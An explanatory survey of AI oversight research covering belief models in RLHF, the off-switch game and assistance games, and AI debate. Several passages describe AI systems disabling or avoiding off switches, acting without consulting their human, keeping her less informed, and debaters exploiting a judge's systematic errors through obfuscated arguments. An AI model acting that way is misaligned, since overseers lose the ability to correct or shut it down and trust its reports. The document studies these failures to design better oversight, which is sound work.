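In a 2017 experiment, raters sometimes praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that correctly modeled the raters' beliefs would treat that praise as approval of grasping, not of placing the hand in front of the ball, because the raters believed they had seen a grasp.

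Another example from Lang and Forré involves code with four relevant features. Suppose the rater values a security hole at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3, and scores these programs:

| Program | Security hole | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
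| D | 1, unnoticed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1, noticed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

A learner that assumes the rater saw everything infers from programs A to D that a security hole is worth 0, because D's score equals the value of its validity. A learner with the right belief model accounts for the rater having missed the hole, so it can't infer a hole's value from these scores or even rule out that the rater likes holes. With program E added, this learner infers a value of −10. The other learner now has two programs with identical features but scores of 3 and −7, and its best compromise is to value a hole at −5.

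The ambiguity disappears if the learner can build the true feature list of anything the AI might do by adding and subtracting multiples of feature lists that the rater sometimes believes. A rater can therefore miss most security holes, as long as they notice some and the learner knows which. Prior knowledge can also fill gaps. In a third example, a child rates stories with four relevant features. The learner needs four suitable stories to work out what the child likes, but only three if it already knows that the child's values for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites.

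### Covering the rater's beliefs with a richer model

The learner in the programming example needs the rater's exact list of features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can instead use a belief model that covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, whatever the rater's values are, some values in that model reproduce both the true returns and the rater's scores. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any values in it that reproduce the scores also give the true returns.

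The covering model can have different features from the rater's model, as long as one fixed linear formula turns its features into the rater's, for both the true strengths and the believed ones. Suppose a rater cares about the total number of errors in a program, while the covering model counts syntax errors and type errors separately. Adding the two counts gives the rater's feature, and the model covers the rater's beliefs if the numbers of syntax and type errors it predicts the rater will notice also add up to the total the rater notices.

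A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Here the learner must infer from the scores that both kinds of error are equally bad, which requires a more varied set of programs than if it had assumed from the start that only the total matters.

### Reading beliefs from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, as the features. Interpretability researchers have used linear formulas to read many human concepts from such activations, which is some reason to expect the activations to cover a rater's features.

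The proposal needs two versions of the model. One reads everything the agent did, and its activations represent the true features. The other reads only what the rater saw, and should understand it no better than the rater does. Developers would fit a linear formula that predicts the rater's scores from the second version's activations. They would then apply the same formula to the first version's activations to score the agent's full behaviour, and train the agent on those scores.

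If the rater's view is only missing information, the same model can serve both roles, as long as its input is limited to that view while developers fit the formula. Apart from this restriction, the method is ordinary RLHF, where reward models may receive information the rater never saw.

The proposal is much more speculative when the rater sees everything but misunderstands it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model can give a false answer while its activations represent the truth. If the activations encode a security hole that the rater missed, the formula will treat the rater's good score as approval of the hole, which is the mistake the belief model should prevent. So the model has to simulate the human in its activations as well as its answers.

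The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. Its evidence is indirect. For example, when an AI model was trained to predict people's choices, its activations also predicted their brain activity. The paper suggests first testing the proposal with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the researchers choose.

### What raters expect the AI to do next

A rater who sees every moment of a clip still doesn't see what comes after it. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, raters judge each action as if the AI would act perfectly from then on. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace perfect play with whatever the rater expects of the AI. The rater's log-odds of preferring one clip to another are a constant times the difference between the clips' values of

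$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)$$

where γ is the discount rate. $A^{\text{belief}}$ measures how much better an action is than the imagined AI's usual behaviour, if that imagined AI takes over afterwards. For example, one clip shows a car taking a short route along a cliff edge and another shows it taking a longer route inland. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be clumsy, that vote may send it over the edge.

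The ideal expectation, by their definition, is one whose votes lead to the best policy that training can reach with the available clips. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls short of that best policy's by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The error matters only if it makes a worse action look best. When it does, the AI loses at most δ each time it reaches that situation, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the loss could be as large as 10. The proof assumes one-step clips, votes without noise, and training that follows every vote and learns each situation separately. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by using the largest one. But a rater can overrate one action and underrate the alternative, so it is safer to use twice the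 largest error.

They also ran simulations on a grid with cliffs. The AI took a random action with a fixed probability that training could not change, and simulated raters voted based on what they assumed that probability to be. The table shows the average return after training.

| Randomness the rater assumed | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
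| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the AI acted randomly 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control did better than raters who correctly assumed the 10% rate.

The researchers tested whether real people's expectations affect their votes by showing participants 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair contained a faster drive that left less room for error and a more cautious one, both legal. Before voting, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no such video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of them to leave 46 in each group.

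People who had watched the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than people who had watched good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that watched no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Before the votes, participants wrote which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated the answers for safety. The ratings were lower in the group that had watched the crashes, which suggests that the video changed what people thought of this car. More general caution could still have affected the votes. The study also didn't test whether the formula predicts votes or whether better-informed raters would train a better driver.

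### Whether a slightly wrong belief model helps

A model of the rater's beliefs can also be wrong, so adding one may only move the misspecification from the model of the rater's choices to the model of their beliefs. An example from Lang and colleagues shows when a belief model is still worth having. Suppose grasping a ball is worth 2 and missing it is worth −1, and the camera is so poor that raters are only two-thirds sure of what they seem to see. They therefore score an apparent grasp at 1 and an apparent miss at 0. A learner that assumes the raters see everything infers that a grasp is worth 1 more than a miss, when it is actually worth 3 more.

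A learner that assumes the raters are 70% sure infers 2.5, which is much closer to the truth. If it assumes 60%, it infers 5, which is as far from the truth as the estimate that ignores beliefs. At 55% it infers 10. A slightly wrong belief model therefore helps in this case, but one that greatly exaggerates the raters' uncertainty gives a worse estimate than ignoring their beliefs.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, in cases without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs produces an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality depends on how informative the observations are. Relative to the size of the returns, it is 18 in the camera example and would be 200 if the raters were only 55% sure.

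If ambiguity remains, even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can produce worse results than no model. Suppose two actions look identical to the rater and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. Standard RLHF gets all three values right. A learner that correctly models the rater as considering the first two actions equally probable can also fit the feedback by valuing them at 10 and −10, which average to 0. An AI with those values would choose the wrong action. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among the values that fit the feedback, and Lang and Forré leave open what happens when a model covers the rater's beliefs only approximately.

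The grid experiment suggests that a partial correction can make results worse. When the AI acted randomly half the time, raters who assumed 10% randomness were closer to the truth than raters who assumed none, but their votes led to a lower return (−10.91 instead of −8.45). However, the experiment varied the raters' own beliefs, not a learner's model of them.

These problems favour methods that require less guessing about what raters believe. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap votes on partial records with some expensive votes on complete ones. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current AI's runs before they vote, since hiding its failures would manipulate the votes. The problems do not justify assuming that raters see everything, which is also a belief model, and a very poor one for an agent that does most of its work out of sight.

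## Assistance games with a partner who can switch the machine off

In an assistance game, the overseer acts alongside the machine as a partner instead of rating its behaviour from outside. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game. Both players share the human's reward function, which is drawn at random at the start from a distribution they both know, but only the human sees which function was drawn. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The machine can do well only by finding out what the human wants, and because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach it.

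In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the pair she values most, a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers only that θ is above 0.5. It makes 90 more paperclips, and the 92 are worth 47.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total value to 51. She does better by making a pair that is worth slightly less to her but gives the robot more information about θ.

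The best pair of strategies assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real machine would face a partner whose strategy it doesn't know. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found an exponentially faster way to solve these games. Their method also lets the designer drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, though the designer must choose another assumption to replace it.

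### The off-switch game

A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. She knows U, while the robot has only accurate beliefs about how likely each value is. It aims only to do what is best for her. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and then she either allows it or switches the robot off. Asking carries no penalty, the game has one round, and her decision is the only further evidence the robot can get about U.

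A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and no other option can do better. The robot strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. This preference depends on the human's decision reflecting U, so the robot would have no reason to preserve a switch that flips at random.

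People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. To see where the line falls, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

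If p is above one half, waiting beats acting only if e is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong. The robot therefore defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. If p is below one half, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, so it waits only if e is below p.

Now suppose that p is 0.8 and the human errs 5% of the time. Acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 7.5. A robot that overestimates her error rate at 30% calculates that waiting is worth only 5, so it acts. This reduces her expected payoff by 1.5 per decision, and harmful actions go ahead in 20% of decisions instead of 1%. If she errs 30% of the time and the robot believes she errs only 5% of the time, it defers when it should act, for an expected loss of 1. If the game repeats, a robot that defers too much may notice its mistake because it sees her decisions, while a robot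 that never asks gets no such evidence.

A robot that is overconfident about its action defers too little, just as one that underrates the human does. As p approaches 1, the human error rate it tolerates falls to zero, so a robot that is certain of U defers only to someone who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with the Boltzmann rule, so the human errs more when less is at stake. With a β of 0.3, she errs about 5% of the time if the action is worth ±10 and 43% of the time if it is worth ±1. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

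$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′(U) is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss that overruling would cause if it were independent of U. If she presses the switch at random, the first term is zero.

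In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was accurate, although the formula may suggest making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single decision with a series of orders. In each round of the simulations, the robot had 10 possible actions, each described by 10 random features, and the human's reward was a weighted sum of the features. She chose which action to order by the Boltzmann rule, with a β of 0.5. (The paper gives this value as 2 because it divides by β instead of multiplying.) The robot estimated her weights from all her orders so far, then took the action with the highest estimated reward,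 even if she had ordered a different one.

With the right model, such a robot eventually obeys only the orders that are actually best. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal version does better than a blindly obedient robot unless the human is perfectly rational. They then examine what happens when the model is wrong.

As with Ana's choice of road, a wrong β does no harm if the robot picks the weights that make her orders most probable. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that combines her orders with prior beliefs, because β determines how much the orders count relative to those beliefs. The second robot is better when its model is correct, but Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may prefer the first, cruder method.

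Missing features are more serious. Suppose a car's model covers only speed and cost. The car can take three routes: one is best on both, one is worst on both, and one is exactly halfway between them. The owner orders the middle route because it is pretty. No weights on speed and cost make that route the best choice, so the car treats the order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

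One proposed test for missing features has the robot obey its first ten orders regardless. For each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the ordered action. A robot with a complete model should nearly always pass this check. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this rule helped robots with missing features and did not hurt robots without them.

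*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass such a test and still do harm. The robot's world model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it takes the bad one. The human always orders the good action, so the robot appears to predict her perfectly.

In Carey's main examples, the machine has a nearly correct model of how the human gives orders but may have the wrong reward function. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever she orders, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, she loses 50. This lowers her average reward by 2.5, which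 is more than all the other cases can add, since she gets at most 2 in each.

Allowing her to order a shutdown doesn't help, because the machine learns from the order which kind of case it is in but still evaluates that case with the faulty reward function. Hard-coding obedience to shutdown orders helps, because she can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down leads even a working machine to switch itself off. Compensating the machine for whatever it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, and fails if it would be slightly better off.

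The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are accurate, so these examples do not contradict it. But they show that the theorem gives no protection against the errors for which people most want an off switch. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

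The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In one example, an AI has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

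| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows the code is modern whenever the AI asks, makes the same choices as before, and the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the AI therefore acts without asking a rational human half the time.

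If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without loss. But giving her a little more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, if she knows only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to always ask her. If she knows the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of the two types of code without asking. Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. In one construction, adding one possible message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does.

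These plans require her to work out what the AI's question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who doesn't make that inference, citing experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other's thinking. In that case, giving her more information can again make the AI defer to her less. It can also lower their shared payoff, which would give the AI a reason to keep her less informed.

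These examples assume that the AI maximises the human's payoff, so when it bypasses her, doing so is best for her. Bypassing her becomes a problem if the payoff leaves out something she cares about, such as staying in control.

### Is the human teaching?

A machine in an assistance game also has to decide how much to read into what its partner does. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal human, who simply pursues her goal, from a teaching human, who picks actions that inform a robot. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching. (Milli and Dragan call the teaching human and the pragmatic robot "pedagogic".)

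Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass half the time, while a teaching human always does. Neither walks on it if it is forbidden. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, becomes certain. If the person was literal, the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false.

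Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot with a literal human does no better than a literal robot with a teaching human. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one because it is the best response to her. If she then starts teaching the literal robot, the result is at least as good, because teaching means improving on literal behaviour with that robot. The result of then switching to a pragmatic robot is also at least as good.

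They tested this with data from 60 online participants in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost participants 2 points. One group earned only the points they scored themselves. The other group also earned whatever a learner who watched them would score on another grid. Robots then had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours each participant had faced.

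As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with teachers, though not significantly. One reason may be that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group. In a simulation with 70.0% teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so the people who didn't teach explain only part of the result.

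Giving the pragmatic robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour did not help either, although the mixture predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan explain that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference. In their artificial example with nine observations, one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does, but gives the correct set of goals a lower probability (12.5% instead of 14.8%). It predicts better because it more accurately represents how often people take an action that only one goal could explain, but a robot that sees that action can identify the goal without this information.

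Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots as easier for people to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1. If a literal robot initially gives the first shape a probability below one third, it builds the second whatever the person does. Even if she puts her block at the side, it thinks the second shape is more likely and puts its own on top. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have put her block on top if she wanted the second shape, so it puts its own at the side.

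This solves the problem only if she is signalling. If the first shape is the goal 20% of the time, the average scores are:

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A literal human who wants the second shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. But with the literal robot, nobody can get the first shape. The pragmatic robot is therefore better for someone who knows how it interprets her, and the literal one is better on average for someone who doesn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proven guarantee also covers only games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

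### An assistant for real people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The training method requires a simulated human, so they built eight and compared them with real players.

Two of the simulated humans tried to maximise reward, one with enough randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated 18 recorded building sessions by five people. The other three used a method called piKL, which plans ahead but stays close to an imitation model. The table shows one or two of each kind. Prediction error measures how poorly each model predicts the actions of people building alone.

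| Simulated human | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight simulated humans and tested every assistant with all eight. The two reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants and the piKL models produced the best. The imitation model predicted individual actions slightly better than piKL, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Choosing a human model by prediction error alone would therefore have produced a worse assistant.

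They then had 16 new people test the assistant trained with the piKL model from the table. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the piKL assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the piKL assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL assistant than alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the piKL assistant often removed the others.

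This is good evidence that an imperfect human model can be accurate enough to train a useful assistant. However, the researchers had the advantage of checking each model against people whose goals they had assigned. The game also had no off switch, so the study did not test whether the assistant would accept being shut down.

### Uncertainty about the human

One reply to all these problems is to make the machine uncertain about the human as well as about her goals. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) supports this by solving the game for any beliefs about the action's value and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics, so a designer doesn't have to assume the Boltzmann rule. The Minecraft assistant already has some of this uncertainty, since its simulated human can represent a mixture of players with different skill levels.

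In the ±10 example, uncertainty about the error rate e doesn't affect a single decision, because the value of waiting depends only on the average of e. Suppose p is 0.8 and the robot thinks e is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. The average is 30%, so it acts without asking. Over many decisions, though, it can learn which rate is right from how often she allows its proposals, which it expects to be 77% of the time if e is 5% and 47% if e is 55%. If she is reliable, deferring gains 1.5 over acting on each later decision, which can easily outweigh what the robot loses by asking at first.

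The objection is that this works only if the actual human is among the possible humans the robot considers. Suppose the robot is sure that 80% of its proposals are good, but only 47% are. A human who errs 5% of the time will allow about 47% of all proposals. The robot concludes that she errs 55% of the time and stops asking her, although almost all her refusals were correct. Each proposal is now worth −0.6 on average, instead of the 4.2 it would have been worth if the robot had kept deferring to her.

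Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robots that do well with a whole class of humans, but this works only if the real human belongs to that class. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, which could introduce new errors.

A larger set of possibilities is still safer than a smaller one, as the results on missing features suggest, but it makes learning harder. If the robot in the last example also doubted its own proposals, it would have two explanations for her refusals and could not tell them apart from the share of proposals she allows. This is a small case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved exists for planners and reward functions. The robot would need other evidence about her, such as her decisions on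 proposals whose value it already knows.

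## Debate and amplification with a judge who is right about small questions

The methods described so far try to learn what a person wants from what the person does. Amplification and debate instead rely on people for correct answers, but only to small questions. Both reduce a question that no person could answer alone to questions that a person can answer.

Suppose Maya needs to know whether a large program ever stores customers' passwords where outsiders could read them. She can't read the whole program, so she asks AI helpers about each file and combines their answers. A helper with a long file can split it into shorter pieces in the same way. This process is called amplification. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, developers then train a new AI to produce by itself the answers that Maya reaches with her helpers. The new AI becomes her helper for harder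 questions, and the cycle repeats. The proposal assumes that Maya can split a question sensibly, answer the smallest pieces correctly and combine the answers without mistakes.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). If one AI tells Maya that the program is safe, its opponent can point to the line that exposes a password, and Maya only has to read that line. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares narrowing the question in this way to how a person splits a hard task into manageable ones. Maya has less to do in debate because the AIs find the relevant piece for her. Debate assumes that she judges this piece correctly, and that telling her a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. With either method she is better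 informed, though she may still miss something that the AIs know and never mention.

### What a reliable judge can settle

Suppose Alice, one of two AI debaters, claims that there are 168 prime numbers between 1 and 1,000. She has to give a count for each half, say 95 up to 500 and 73 above. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half whose count he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After at most ten halvings, one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime and whether Alice's counts add up. If her total is wrong, at least one half must have a wrong count, so Bob can trace the error to a single number, which he can't do if she counted correctly.

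The same game works for much larger questions. Counting the primes with up to 30 digits by checking a billion numbers per second would take about 30 trillion years, but a debate about the total takes about 100 halvings.

*AI safety via debate* generalizes this result by treating the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI presents a solution and the judge only has to check it, the class grows to NP. With two debaters who play perfectly and take a polynomial number of turns, it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one by one and store only its place and the running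 total. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Perfect play requires Bob to know which half Alice miscounted, and for 30-digit numbers he may be unable to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original result lets the honest debater simulate an exponential number of steps. The paper presents debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many.

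The judge, by contrast, has very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has about a million simple steps, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob chose, one for Alice's result at that step and two for its inputs. But their theorems assume the judge is a machine that never makes a mistake. Because the outcome depends on a single step, misjudging that step reverses it.

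### Ten wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose the judge is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 numbers, all composites that the judge takes for primes, such as 91 (7 × 13). The judge would be wrong about a randomly chosen number 1% of the time.

Alice now claims that there are 169 primes, counting 91 as one of them. All her counts for ranges without 91 are correct, so Bob's only valid challenges lead to 91, where the judge rules that she is right. She wins every time, although Bob makes no mistake. By counting more of the ten numbers as prime, she can defend any total up to 178.

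If the judge's errors were random, so that any ruling had a 1% chance of being wrong, Alice would win with a false total only 1% of the time. A majority vote of three such judges would reduce this to 0.03%. But the vote doesn't help if all three judges make the same error, such as believing that 91 is prime.

In amplification, the person's answers to all 1,000 questions count, so the same ten errors bring the total to 178, which is 6% too high. Nobody steers the person towards the ten bad questions, but the person can't avoid them either. An error of 6% may be tolerable in a count, but not in Maya's case, where overlooking a single exposed password makes the final answer wrong.

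Debate training gives the AIs a reason to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human rater.) They think that with current models and protocols, debate training leads by default to exploiting the judge, unless developers restrict the debaters. In their tests, limiting arguments to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Their judge was a weaker AI model, so the experiment shows that debaters learn to exploit a judge, but not how easily they would exploit a person.

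*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists personal assumptions, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error in human feedback.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, proposed a partial remedy in 2025 in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of at most this fraction of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob may replace the human's answer with his own.

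If ε is 1%, Bob can choose the ten numbers that the judge gets wrong, and Alice's claim of 169 primes fails. But he can also choose ten real primes, declare them composite and defeat the true claim of 168, so the rule blocks some true claims as well as false ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors. She could still show that there are at least 140 primes, for example, because the judge's mistakes could hide at most 10 of the 168 and Bob's choices another 10, which leaves 148.

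For most subjects, Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether to overrule the human on each question, always starting from the same saved state. Developers could check a random sample of questions to see that it doesn't overrule the human too often. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

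It is also unclear whether the 1% should be a share of the questions people normally face or of the questions trained debaters put to the judge. The judge in the example is wrong about 1% of all numbers, but about 100% of the numbers on which Alice's false claims end up resting. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe. Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

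A reader of Irving's post raised the opposite worry. The questions that matter for any one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could overrule the human on every one of them, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in the discussion was to have larger and more expert teams spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which would set ε without measuring how often people are wrong.

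### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge answers every small question correctly. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a particular 617-digit number is prime. Alice says it is, because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, and she splits this range in half. Bob has run a quick test that shows the number is composite but not what divides it. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one number in the range divides it, and Bob does not know which half contains that divisor. He has to guess at each of about 1,000 halvings, and one wrong guess leads the judge to a range in which Alice is right.

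This is an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Elizabeth Barnes described the problem in 2020 with a primality example, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarizes it as long, complicated chains of argument that an honest debater cannot rebut simply and briefly. Bob could show the judge his quick test here, but many questions may have no such shortcut. The rules also can't let him simply say there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

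Researchers at OpenAI identified the problem in 2019, in work that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in OpenAI's studies with people could win by using obfuscated arguments or ambiguous language. To counter ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater may question an earlier saved copy of the opponent. That copy can't adjust what it meant to suit what happens later in the debate. Cross-examination doesn't help Bob in the example, because Alice's claims are clear.

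*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives Bob a different task. He estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be right, instead of finding the part that is wrong, and Alice has to show that an estimate is off. Suppose she divides the range into 1,000 equal parts. Bob can give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the divisor. These chances add up to one expected flaw, so he does not have to accept her conclusion. Alice can't show that any of his estimates is wrong unless she knows more than he does about where the divisor is.

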